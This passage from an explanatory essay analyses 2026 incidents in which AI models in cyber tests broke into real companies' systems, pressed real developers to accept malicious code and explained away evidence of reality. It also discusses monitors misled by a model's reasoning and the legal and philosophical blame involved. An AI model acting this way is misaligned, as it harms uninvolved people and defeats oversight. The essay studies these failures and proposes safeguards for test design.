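Opus 4.7 told the researchers in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation to access the company's system. When they then asked who had authorised this and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The research model also admitted to some bias in every answer. These admissions are weak evidence because the questions contained strong hints. The questioner had first described to the research model how it was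 explaining away the evidence, and a model that tends to agree with people might have confessed too.

Another comparison was meant to measure bias directly. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

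Part of that gap may be reasonable, because the separate copies had not read what came before, including, it seems, the false statement about internet access. Someone who has good reason to think a place is a stage set should need more evidence to conclude that it is real. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after the evidence = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where the odds are those of the internet being real and each r is how many times likelier that sign is on the real internet than in a simulation. Suppose a model trusts its operator enough to start out 99% sure of a simulation, and then sees independent signs that are each three times likelier on the real internet. After four signs, the chance that the internet is real is 45%, and after five it is 71%. If the simulation is very good, though, each r is close to 1 and even many signs prove little.

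The false statement therefore gave the models an excuse at the beginning, but it explains less well how they handled later evidence. When security scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. Its answers also changed depending on how privately it was asked, which has nothing to do with whether a server is real.

The interpretability evidence, which comes from examining the numbers inside the model, is weaker. One tool translates those numbers into short English explanations. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulated environment, the explanations indicated that the environment was real. Another tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text, though the model had written no such words there. Both results suggest that the model had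 doubts it didn't express. But the first tool can produce false explanations and the second only scores single words, and Anthropic considers the findings inconclusive by themselves.

The models' stated beliefs could mislead software as well as people. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results. The monitor had apparently treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true, much as Anthropic's own investigators had in July.

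### Other models in the same position

Kelley's question from the discussion of prompts, whether others react in the same way, also applies here. Anthropic placed other Claude models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and sampled one turn from each. Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time. Every other model declined more often, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined every time. This suggests that the false statement alone does not explain what Mythos 5 did, since the other models were given the same one.

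The research model's transcript gave a different result. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 almost never declined either when placed at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours. The situation seems to explain more of that incident, although a single turn in the middle of another model's work is weak evidence of how a model would behave from the beginning.

To test that, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. An AI auditor ran the scenario and played the other parts. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In separate tasks that were impossible without probing or breaking a simulated barrier, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.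 Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor was actively trying to provoke harmful behaviour. A more serious problem is that the test may not show what the models would do to a real company. Whenever they did serious harm in the capture-the-flag simulation, they first stated, correctly, that something about it was fake. If they concluded this because the supposed humans wrote like chatbots, their conclusion was sensible and the test shows little about how they would treat a real company. The test shows a good deal about that if they would have reached the same conclusion anywhere.

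Anthropic looked for the cause in training and found no single cause. Many training tasks take place on simulated websites, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. The rate fell as training went on, which suggests that training did not consistently reward the behaviour.

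Anthropic is more confident about one of its own decisions. It now calls removing deliberately impossible tasks from Mythos 5's training a mistake, and thinks this likely contributed to the model's behaviour. It had trained one version with these tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and one without them. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

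Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models and decisions are in question. In his follow-up letter, Casar complained that the company had withheld the logs and said little about the results of its experiments. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, and it agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

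METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents by early November 2026. Its other recent work on Anthropic concerns different questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August. A METR report of 5 November on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

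### Recklessness in the criminal law

Anthropic's definition of recklessness, unlike the usual one in criminal law, does not require the model to have noticed any danger. Under the Model Penal Code, a template many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is at most negligent.

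In the English case *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords overturned their convictions because the boys were reckless only if they were aware of the risk, even if it would have been obvious to an adult.

Mythos 5 comes closer to the legal definition than the boys did. Before anyone questioned it, it considered in its reasoning that the registry might be real and that publishing the package would then be wrong, but it went ahead, "fairly confident" that the registry was not real. A person who had written down the same reasoning would have trouble claiming that he was unaware of the danger. Even a 5% risk could be unjustifiable, because the law weighs the chance of harm against its severity and the reason for taking the risk. A surgeon may take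 a larger risk to save a patient's life, but winning a hacking exercise is a poor reason to risk spreading malware to strangers.

Opus 4.7 had no doubt that the company was real, so its fault depends on whether it thought it had permission. When the researchers asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. If those estimates reflect what it would have said during the attack, it accepted a one-in-four chance of stealing from an uninvolved company. They may not, because it raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns of the original decision. A person who never considered that question would be negligent rather than reckless.

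Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the law treats someone as if he knew a fact that he took care not to learn. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it was a copy.

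None of the Claude models clearly fits this description. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent, but failing to check is different from deliberately avoiding the answer. There is also little evidence that it privately thought the target was very likely real. The research model didn't avoid the question, since it ran repeated tests and then misread the results.

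Biased reasoning resembles a case in William Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner knows his ship is old and may need repairs. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages it has survived, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing it is safe. The ship sinks. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

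One objection is that people cannot simply choose what to believe, so it would be fairer to blame the shipowner for what he did. Clifford answers that a man who cannot give up his belief can still have the ship inspected. This reply fits the Claude incidents because nobody has to establish what the models believed. Mythos 5 could have declined to publish the package whether or not it thought the registry was simulated. Clifford's last point also applies to the simulated exercises, where a model that talked itself into the right conclusion for bad reasons would deserve no credit for it.

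### What the false statement excuses

English criminal law can excuse honest mistakes. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), Williams hit a man he thought was attacking a youth in the street. The man was actually trying to detain the youth for robbing a woman. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because the jury should have judged Williams on the facts as he honestly believed them, even if his belief was unreasonable. But where the law punishes negligence, an unreasonable mistake is no defence.

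Anthropic's false statement that the internet was out of reach would remove most of the blame from a person in the models' position for the first contact with a real system. Anthropic had also asked for an attack and set no limits.

The false statement would excuse much less of what followed. Being told there was no internet access did not entitle Opus 4.7 to attack a company it knew was real, or to delete a user's account when its task was to find a name. Mythos 5 could more plausibly claim to have been mistaken, but its mistake became harder to defend with every hour it spent getting past the registry's obstacles. The missing scope also partly excuses both models, but a human contestant would probably have asked somebody before trying to get money for a phone number.

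The models could not really ask anyone, because they worked for hours without a human reply. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit, as a careful person would have, but the software prevented it. The research model might have quit if it had been able to. When Anthropic reran it from just after its target had shut down, with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command within four turns every time. These two incidents reflect worse on the people who built and ran the tests than the other two do, because they left the models with an impossible task and no way to stop.

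Anthropic was at fault for telling its models something it had not properly checked. It did not lie to them, since neither it nor its contractor, Irregular, knew about the open connection. Irregular's share of the fault depends on the separate duties of the two companies. The harm required both the open connection and the models' persistence, so each has a full degree of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Any blame for the persistence also falls on Anthropic, which trained the models and had already reported milder forms of both problems in earlier ones.

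A criminal who wants to rob a real company could deliberately tell a model the same falsehood, that the company is a practice target. A model that treated the claim as true would have much the same excuse as Mythos 5. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Even for a developer that relies on such filters, a model whose reasoning can lead it to accept the false story has a known weakness that a real attacker may exploit.

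## Whether an AI model can be blamed at all

Comparing Mythos 5 with a reckless person doesn't settle whether the model itself deserves blame, because blame makes sense only for certain kinds of things. A driver may get angry at a car that breaks down, but he doesn't think it owes him an apology.

The usual argument against blaming a language model has four steps:

1. To deserve blame for an act, one must understand what one is doing, have control over it and be able to answer for it.
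2. Current language models lack at least one of these capacities.
3. Current language models therefore do not deserve blame.
4. Any blame for what they do therefore belongs to people.

The fourth step uses the phrase "any blame" because there may be none, as in Matthias's responsibility gaps. Most of the disagreement is about the second step. An opponent has to show either that models have all three capacities or that blame does not require the one they lack.

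### Understanding

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, distinguishes states that mean something to whatever has them from states that have only the meaning other people give them. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning, because the number means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, arguing that they learn statistical patterns in text without grasping what the words refer to. On this view, when a model writes that forging invoices is wrong, the sentence means something to the reader but nothing to the model.

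*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites failures in models' behaviour as evidence that they lack robust moral competence, which it defines as the ability to identify what matters morally in a situation and judge it appropriately. One difficulty is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of a stable one of its own.

The best objection is that a low-level description of a system doesn't show whether the system understands anything. One could describe a brain as cells that turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, which would leave out understanding without disproving it. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He writes that sampling, in which a model generates its own text, plays no part in training, but in reinforcement learning developers score the model's answers and use the scores to adjust the model. He could reply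 that any meaning still comes from whoever chose the scores. That may be right, but it depends on a disputed theory of meaning.

### Control

A language model generates text one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for each candidate and usually picks one partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness does not make an act one's own.

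Compatibilists, who think responsibility is possible even if every act has a cause, can agree with him about randomness and still reject his conclusion. Many of them hold that people control their conduct if they would have acted differently given a good reason to. By that standard, some models have partial control, since Opus 4.7 mostly stopped attacking a company once a notice forbade it. Keshet accepts that control involves responding to reasons, but denies that a model recognises them as reasons. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this disagreement.

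Another doubt about a model's control is that its developers shaped how it reasons. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who program a man to reason selfishly, and as a result he commits a murder. The man responds to reasons, but many people hesitate to blame him because others designed the way he weighs them. Developers likewise choose a model's training, and they can compare several versions before releasing one. This gives them more control over a model than any parent has over a child, although people do not choose their upbringing either.

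### Answering for itself

A model can explain its conduct and apologise for it, but the explanation may not describe what caused the conduct, as Anthropic found when it questioned its own models. The apology commits nobody to anything, and another copy of the model may be doing the same thing at that moment with no record of the apology.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore argues that the person who sets an AI agent's agenda is answerable for it, because others can reasonably ask her to justify it. She may be to blame for what happened, but only if she can neither justify nor excuse it.

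The most promising objection compares models with companies. A company has no feelings, but people can hold it to account because it keeps records, owns assets and can change its rules. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that accountability does not depend on consciousness. In its example, a "ghost AI" divides a dead person's property among relatives and runs a charitable foundation in the spirit of his values. Its accountability depends on whether it is a good executor, not on whether it can intend or suffer. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly treats standing in a moral practice as something people confer, so inspecting a model's internals could not reveal it.

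These arguments show that people could make a model accountable in some sense, for example by giving it a fund to compensate victims. They don't show that anyone has done so, and a model with such a fund would be liable but not necessarily guilty. Of the three requirements, answerability therefore gives the most secure grounds for not blaming current models, because it depends least on what happens inside them.

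### Moral agency without guilt

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. They count anything whose actions can cause good or evil as a moral agent, whether or not it has free will or mental states. A program that forges invoices could therefore be a moral agent and a source of evil, and people could modify it or shut it down without asking whether it deserved this.

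*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, objects that a program can look autonomous to its user but not to its designer. It argues that a program controlled by a table of rules it cannot change is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. A language model's weights resemble such a table in that they do not change during a test, but no designer wrote them as rules or can read them as rules.

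Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further than Floridi and Sanders and argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy. They mean this only in the sense of attributability, where an act reflects badly on the agent because it expresses the agent's own "quality of will", such as indifference to other people. Suppose the model in the invoice case is told only to balance the accounts, but forges invoices in most runs despite warnings that this would cheat suppliers. On this view, the forgery could reflect something about the model and not just its prompt. This would not by itself show that the model deserves to suffer for it.

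Whether to express blame towards a model is a more practical question. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming AI systems can serve some of the same important functions as blaming people, and that this is a good reason to do it, though other reasons could outweigh it. People can use blame to reaffirm a rule or protest on a victim's behalf. Condemning a model's forgery in a public report might do both, but so might condemning the developer for releasing the model.

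### When the tester supplies the villain's part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a different reason to hesitate before blaming a model. A language model continues a text in a plausible way, so it writes as whatever character the text introduces, whether that is a helpful assistant or a tester's crooked accountant. Its training data contain many villains, including AI systems that turn on people to protect themselves.

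Summerfield and colleagues compared a model with an actor. Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare it with improvised theatre, since the model does not settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may instead just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, so if the final answer is regenerated, it may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, a model that forges an invoice at the end of a long test may not have planned to do so at the start. The comparison is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they act, because they can record a plan and then follow it.

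On this account, a model's behavior is "role-play all the way down", so a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, does not expose a hidden self with its own goals. When a tester casts the model as a villain, the output shows that the model can play one, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do in another role.

Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models, which have not been further trained to be helpful and safe, and said it was unclear how well it would apply after such training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a newer theory meant to fill that gap, the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. On this theory, further training does not remove the other characters but makes the assistant much more likely than the rest. If a tester asks the assistant only to balance the accounts and it commits forgery, the tester did not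 prompt it to play a villain. The developer trained the assistant character and has to explain its conduct.

Even when the tester writes the part, the developer's training affects how the model plays it. Sutradhar and Roger's retrained model, for example, blackmailed the executive much less often than the original did in the same role. The harm can also be real even if the model is only role-playing. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone who had sent real money to a bank account would hardly be consoled to learn that the AI was only playing a role.

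### Defective, misaligned or guilty

People who say that a model "did wrong" may mean any of three things, which call for different responses.

| Claim | Meaning | What it asks people to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model is defective | It does not perform as its maker promised or users may reasonably expect | Repair or withdraw it, warn users and compensate anyone it harmed |
| The model is misaligned | It tends to act against what its developer or the public wants | Find out how far the tendency extends, change the training and restrict the model meanwhile |
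| The model is guilty | It did wrong and deserves blame for it | Condemn it, demand an apology and perhaps punish it |

If the office model adds sales tax to an invoice twice because its calculator is faulty, it is defective but not misaligned. If the model works perfectly and forges invoices to make the accounts balance, it is misaligned, and a customer could fairly call it defective too. A model that a fraudster trained to forge invoices is aligned with the fraudster and misaligned with everyone else, so calling a model misaligned requires saying with whom.

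The claims also require different evidence. One wrong invoice can prove a defect, but misalignment is a tendency, so establishing it normally takes repeated runs and varied prompts. Proving guilt would also require showing that the model has the capacities discussed above. In its July account of the hacking incidents, Anthropic called for better isolation of its tests, and in its September reassessment it called for changes in training. Neither recommendation depended on whether Claude deserved blame.

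Retraining a model has a different justification from punishing it, though the two may look alike. If real users could trick the model in the same way a tester did, the developer has no reason to retrain it less thoroughly because it was tricked.

### How people divide the blame

Many people blame models regardless of these arguments. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. In a scenario where the chatbot supplied academic references that were probably invented, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user.

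The difference between 13 and 11 could easily be due to chance. The shift between scenarios is more informative, and participants' explanations suggest a reason. Those who blamed the company often suspected deliberate design, while those who blamed the model mentioned bias or how it naturally responds to input. But each type of manipulation appeared in only one scenario, so other details may have contributed to the shift.

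Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a situation closer to a safety test. They told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from the user. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

| Who decided what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
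|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Each row comes from a separate group of just over 50 people. The first row resembles a capability evaluation and the second a propensity evaluation. People seem to draw much the same distinction as philosophers who ask who chose the harmful means. It made little difference whether the AI also chose the goal.

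Carro and Lagnado found that participants blamed an AI much less than a person for following orders. A person who hacked accounts on an AI's instructions received a blame score of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that followed a person's instructions.

In another experiment, participants also rated the AI's developer. Ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had only asked for money, but ratings of the AI hardly changed. In one version, the developer released the system even though its security tests had revealed the danger. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the two developers about equally. The versions also differed in what the user had asked for, so the comparison is not clean. If the result held up in a cleaner comparison, it would be discouraging for a developer deciding whether to test.

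None of these participants judged a red-team exercise. Carro and Lagnado note that the person ordering the hack might be a tester, and that telling people so could change their judgments. A score of 86.7 for someone who wants to rob a bank is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge a contractor trying to prevent a robbery.

### Whether blaming the model lets its makers off

An essay on AIhub argues that calling a system's independence "moral agency" gives people a way to deflect responsibility. The worry is reasonable, but sharing responsibility with a model does not necessarily reduce anyone else's. On Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, for example, the model's decision and the developer's omission can both get the full score. But when a court divides fault into percentages, assigning more to one party leaves less for the others.

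Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot legally be at fault. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted business data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

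Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. About two-thirds of participants rated the AI systems they use at zero for both pain and pleasure, so the jurors who blamed the AI generally did not do so because they thought it had feelings. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and gave the company no separate share, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

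Three jurors who gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript illustrate what happened next.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept the other parties in the same proportions, which means replacing each share s with

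100s / (100 − a),

where a is the AI's share. The third moved blame away from the company. If the loss were $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under the first verdict and $30,000 under the third, and the victim would recover $90,000 or $75,000.

How often blame "leaks" in this way depends on which revision counts as neutral. If the company should absorb all the reassigned blame, some leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 verdicts (73%). If the remaining shares should only grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favoured the company, because it excludes jurors who only rescaled their answers. But no comparison group answered the same question twice, so some of the 26 may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

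Blaming the model can therefore reduce what its deployer owes, although in most verdicts the deployer's share at least kept pace with the others. This reduction also depends on courts not treating an AI system like an employee. If they did, Nguyen and colleagues point out, the deployer would bear the system's whole share of fault in addition to its own. Blaming the model would then add to what the deployer owes. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for 64%.

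## The duties and legal risks of test designers

A test designer can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test. This happened in two ways in 2026. The contractor Irregular left a network open by mistake, and models from four developers reached the internet through it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, opened its network on purpose, and a model used it to try to deceive real programmers.

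### The contractor's mistake

Irregular built the test environments in the Claude incidents and also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. The contractor's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a scenario that measured whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The engineers invented a name for the company and looked for real ones like it, but missed a little-known website with a matching domain. They gave each model the name and the internal addresses where it would find the fictional company. In fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, a model left those addresses and attacked somebody's real systems.

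Irregular describes this as one underlying issue, but it had several victims. Meta's model, which CTech identifies as Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a software flaw to enter another company's systems. It also changed part of that company's internal environment, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*. According to a company post quoted by Willison (2026), an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same domain as the fictional target.

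Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini worked out a password at the company that shared the fictional name. In two other runs, it found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it identified the systems as real. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins only in late July, when Irregular told its customers.

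Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and Irregular accepts that it made the error. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and had fixed the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

The contractor's admission does not clear its customers. A developer that hands over a powerful model without its usual safeguards can ask for proof that the network is sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. If a customer set that deadline, it is partly responsible for how little time the engineers had to check their work.

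Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. That may be true, but it does not excuse the designer, because if many real websites are that easy to enter, a hacking model with an open connection is more likely to hurt somebody, and the designer has more reason to check the connection.

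### The institute's decision

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two practice networks with the developers' cyber filters off. AISI gave the models internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the models needed to download tools. The researchers later found that, in 10 of the runs, models had taken a total of 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

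In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a project maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The model had written in its reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real. It still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

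AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. A monitor designed to follow the test itself might have caught the behaviour sooner, but AISI did not have one.

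In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the scope. AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone either, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. The faulty prompts only partly explain what happened, since some models behaved this way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

### Accepting a risk and failing to notice one

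AISI knew that its models could reach the internet, and Irregular did not. This knowledge does not necessarily make AISI more at fault, even though criminal law usually treats recklessness as worse than negligence, because a person who knows about a risk can have a good reason to take it and can prepare for it. For example, a fire brigade that burns down a derelict house for practice knows the fire could spread, so it brings hoses and warns the neighbours. Someone who burns down the same house by forgetting a pan on the stove has made no such preparations.

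AISI had a good reason to open the network but did too little to prepare. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment "quickly enough". Two warnings came on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action. AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Although cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving strangers, and four days is a short time to change a procedure, AISI already had finer network controls, which it used in all its other evaluations.

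AISI also did not accept the risk that materialised. It knew that the models could use the internet, but says it did not anticipate that they would target people. Its position is closer to Irregular's in that respect, and the question for both is what a careful designer would have foreseen.

American courts sometimes approach such questions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if he leaves out a precaution when

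B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss.

For a single run of Irregular's scenario, the probability of a loss, P, is tiny. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 and the average loss is $200,000, an invented figure. The expected loss is then $20 per run, too little to justify much checking. But one check of the network protects every run in that environment, and over 10,000 runs the expected loss is $200,000. Irregular repaired the fault within a day of finding it. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls sealing off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models, suspects that the industry needs new best practices and not just better compliance with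 the old ones.

The formula applies to each precaution separately. Sealing the network would have made AISI's test less realistic, so the burden (B) of that precaution was substantial. Telling the models not to contact real people would have taken almost no effort, and a live monitor would have cost some money but barely reduced realism. AISI could therefore have been right to open the network and still be at fault for not monitoring it.

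Hand's formula does not specify which probability the designer should have used, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame has the same problem. A designer in 2025 could plausibly have estimated a low probability. Since the summer of 2026, it has been hard for any designer to claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

### What a careful designer owes outsiders

The incidents suggest six duties, each of which might have prevented a harm or made it smaller.

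| Duty | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Verify that the network is sealed | Models from four developers reached the internet from Irregular's environment |
| State what the model may and may not touch | AISI's models had no instruction to leave real people alone |
| Choose a fictional target that matches no real organisation | Gemini and an OpenAI model attacked real systems whose names matched the fictional target |
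| Monitor the run live and be able to end it | AISI's models acted without permission for up to three days |
| Set a task the model can solve, or let it give up | An early Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task and could not |
| Tell victims promptly | Google did not learn until late July about break-ins that Gemini committed in May |

Anthropic now requires most of this from its partners. On 31 August it published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and said it follows them internally too. By default, the test environment must have no internet access and may connect only to the model. The partner must verify this before every evaluation. It must also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. That trial run would probably have exposed Irregular's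 open connection before the real tests began.

Irregular says that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Irregular has nevertheless cut off access entirely until it has a new process for containing models. Anthropic allows exceptions to a sealed network if it and the partner can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its scope.

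Every prompt must now state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Irregular's instructions already included the fictional company's location, but Anthropic found that none of the prompts in the four Claude incidents specified which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where its target is doesn't tell it that other systems are off limits. Anthropic also wants partners to phrase boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves the network open, the order still applies, but the description becomes false and may convince the model that nothing it finds is real.

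Partners must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model leaves the test's scope. Irregular explains that this is hard because a model in a hacking test behaves suspiciously all the time, so ordinary security software raises alarms about conduct that the test permits. The monitor therefore needs information about the test's scope. Monitoring is easier in a sealed environment, where any connection to an outside address is a sign that something is wrong, regardless of how the model explains it. Checking for such connections would also guard against a weakness Anthropic found in one of its own monitors, which had relied on the model's claim that everything was simulated.

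Anthropic's published practices contain no rule about fictional names. Irregular intends to recheck such names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check. Designers could also use an ending such as ".test", which the internet's standards body reserved in 1999 so that nobody could register it. But the model might recognise the name as fictional and behave differently, and a designer who wants a more convincing name has to keep checking that nobody has registered it.

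The practices don't mention notifying victims either. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the model had left behind and warn the users it had approached. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google told the three companies and federal authorities but did not tell the public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google's reason was that Gemini had done no damage. The company compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them to the owner.

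The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not. Public notice also helps people other than the victims. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face about its models' attack, Anthropic might not have searched its own records, and Irregular's network might have stayed open longer.

### Testing from outside

Independent researchers usually test released products through ordinary accounts, without the developer's help. They generally cannot turn off the filters around a model, and if they only collect text, they have no network to isolate. Their tests are therefore less dangerous to outsiders than AISI's or Irregular's. But a researcher who gives a model email or internet access is designing a test environment, and owes outsiders the same care as a company would.

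Outside researchers also take legal risks that an invited contractor mostly avoids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the major developers' terms of service prohibited much of what a red teamer does, including jailbreaks. A developer could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The paper reports suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. It does not refund suspended accounts, and the cost can quickly reach hundreds of dollars.

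Some researchers respond by choosing safer subjects, such as text instead of images. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who continued the research, so it leaves out anyone the risk deterred altogether and may understate the effect.

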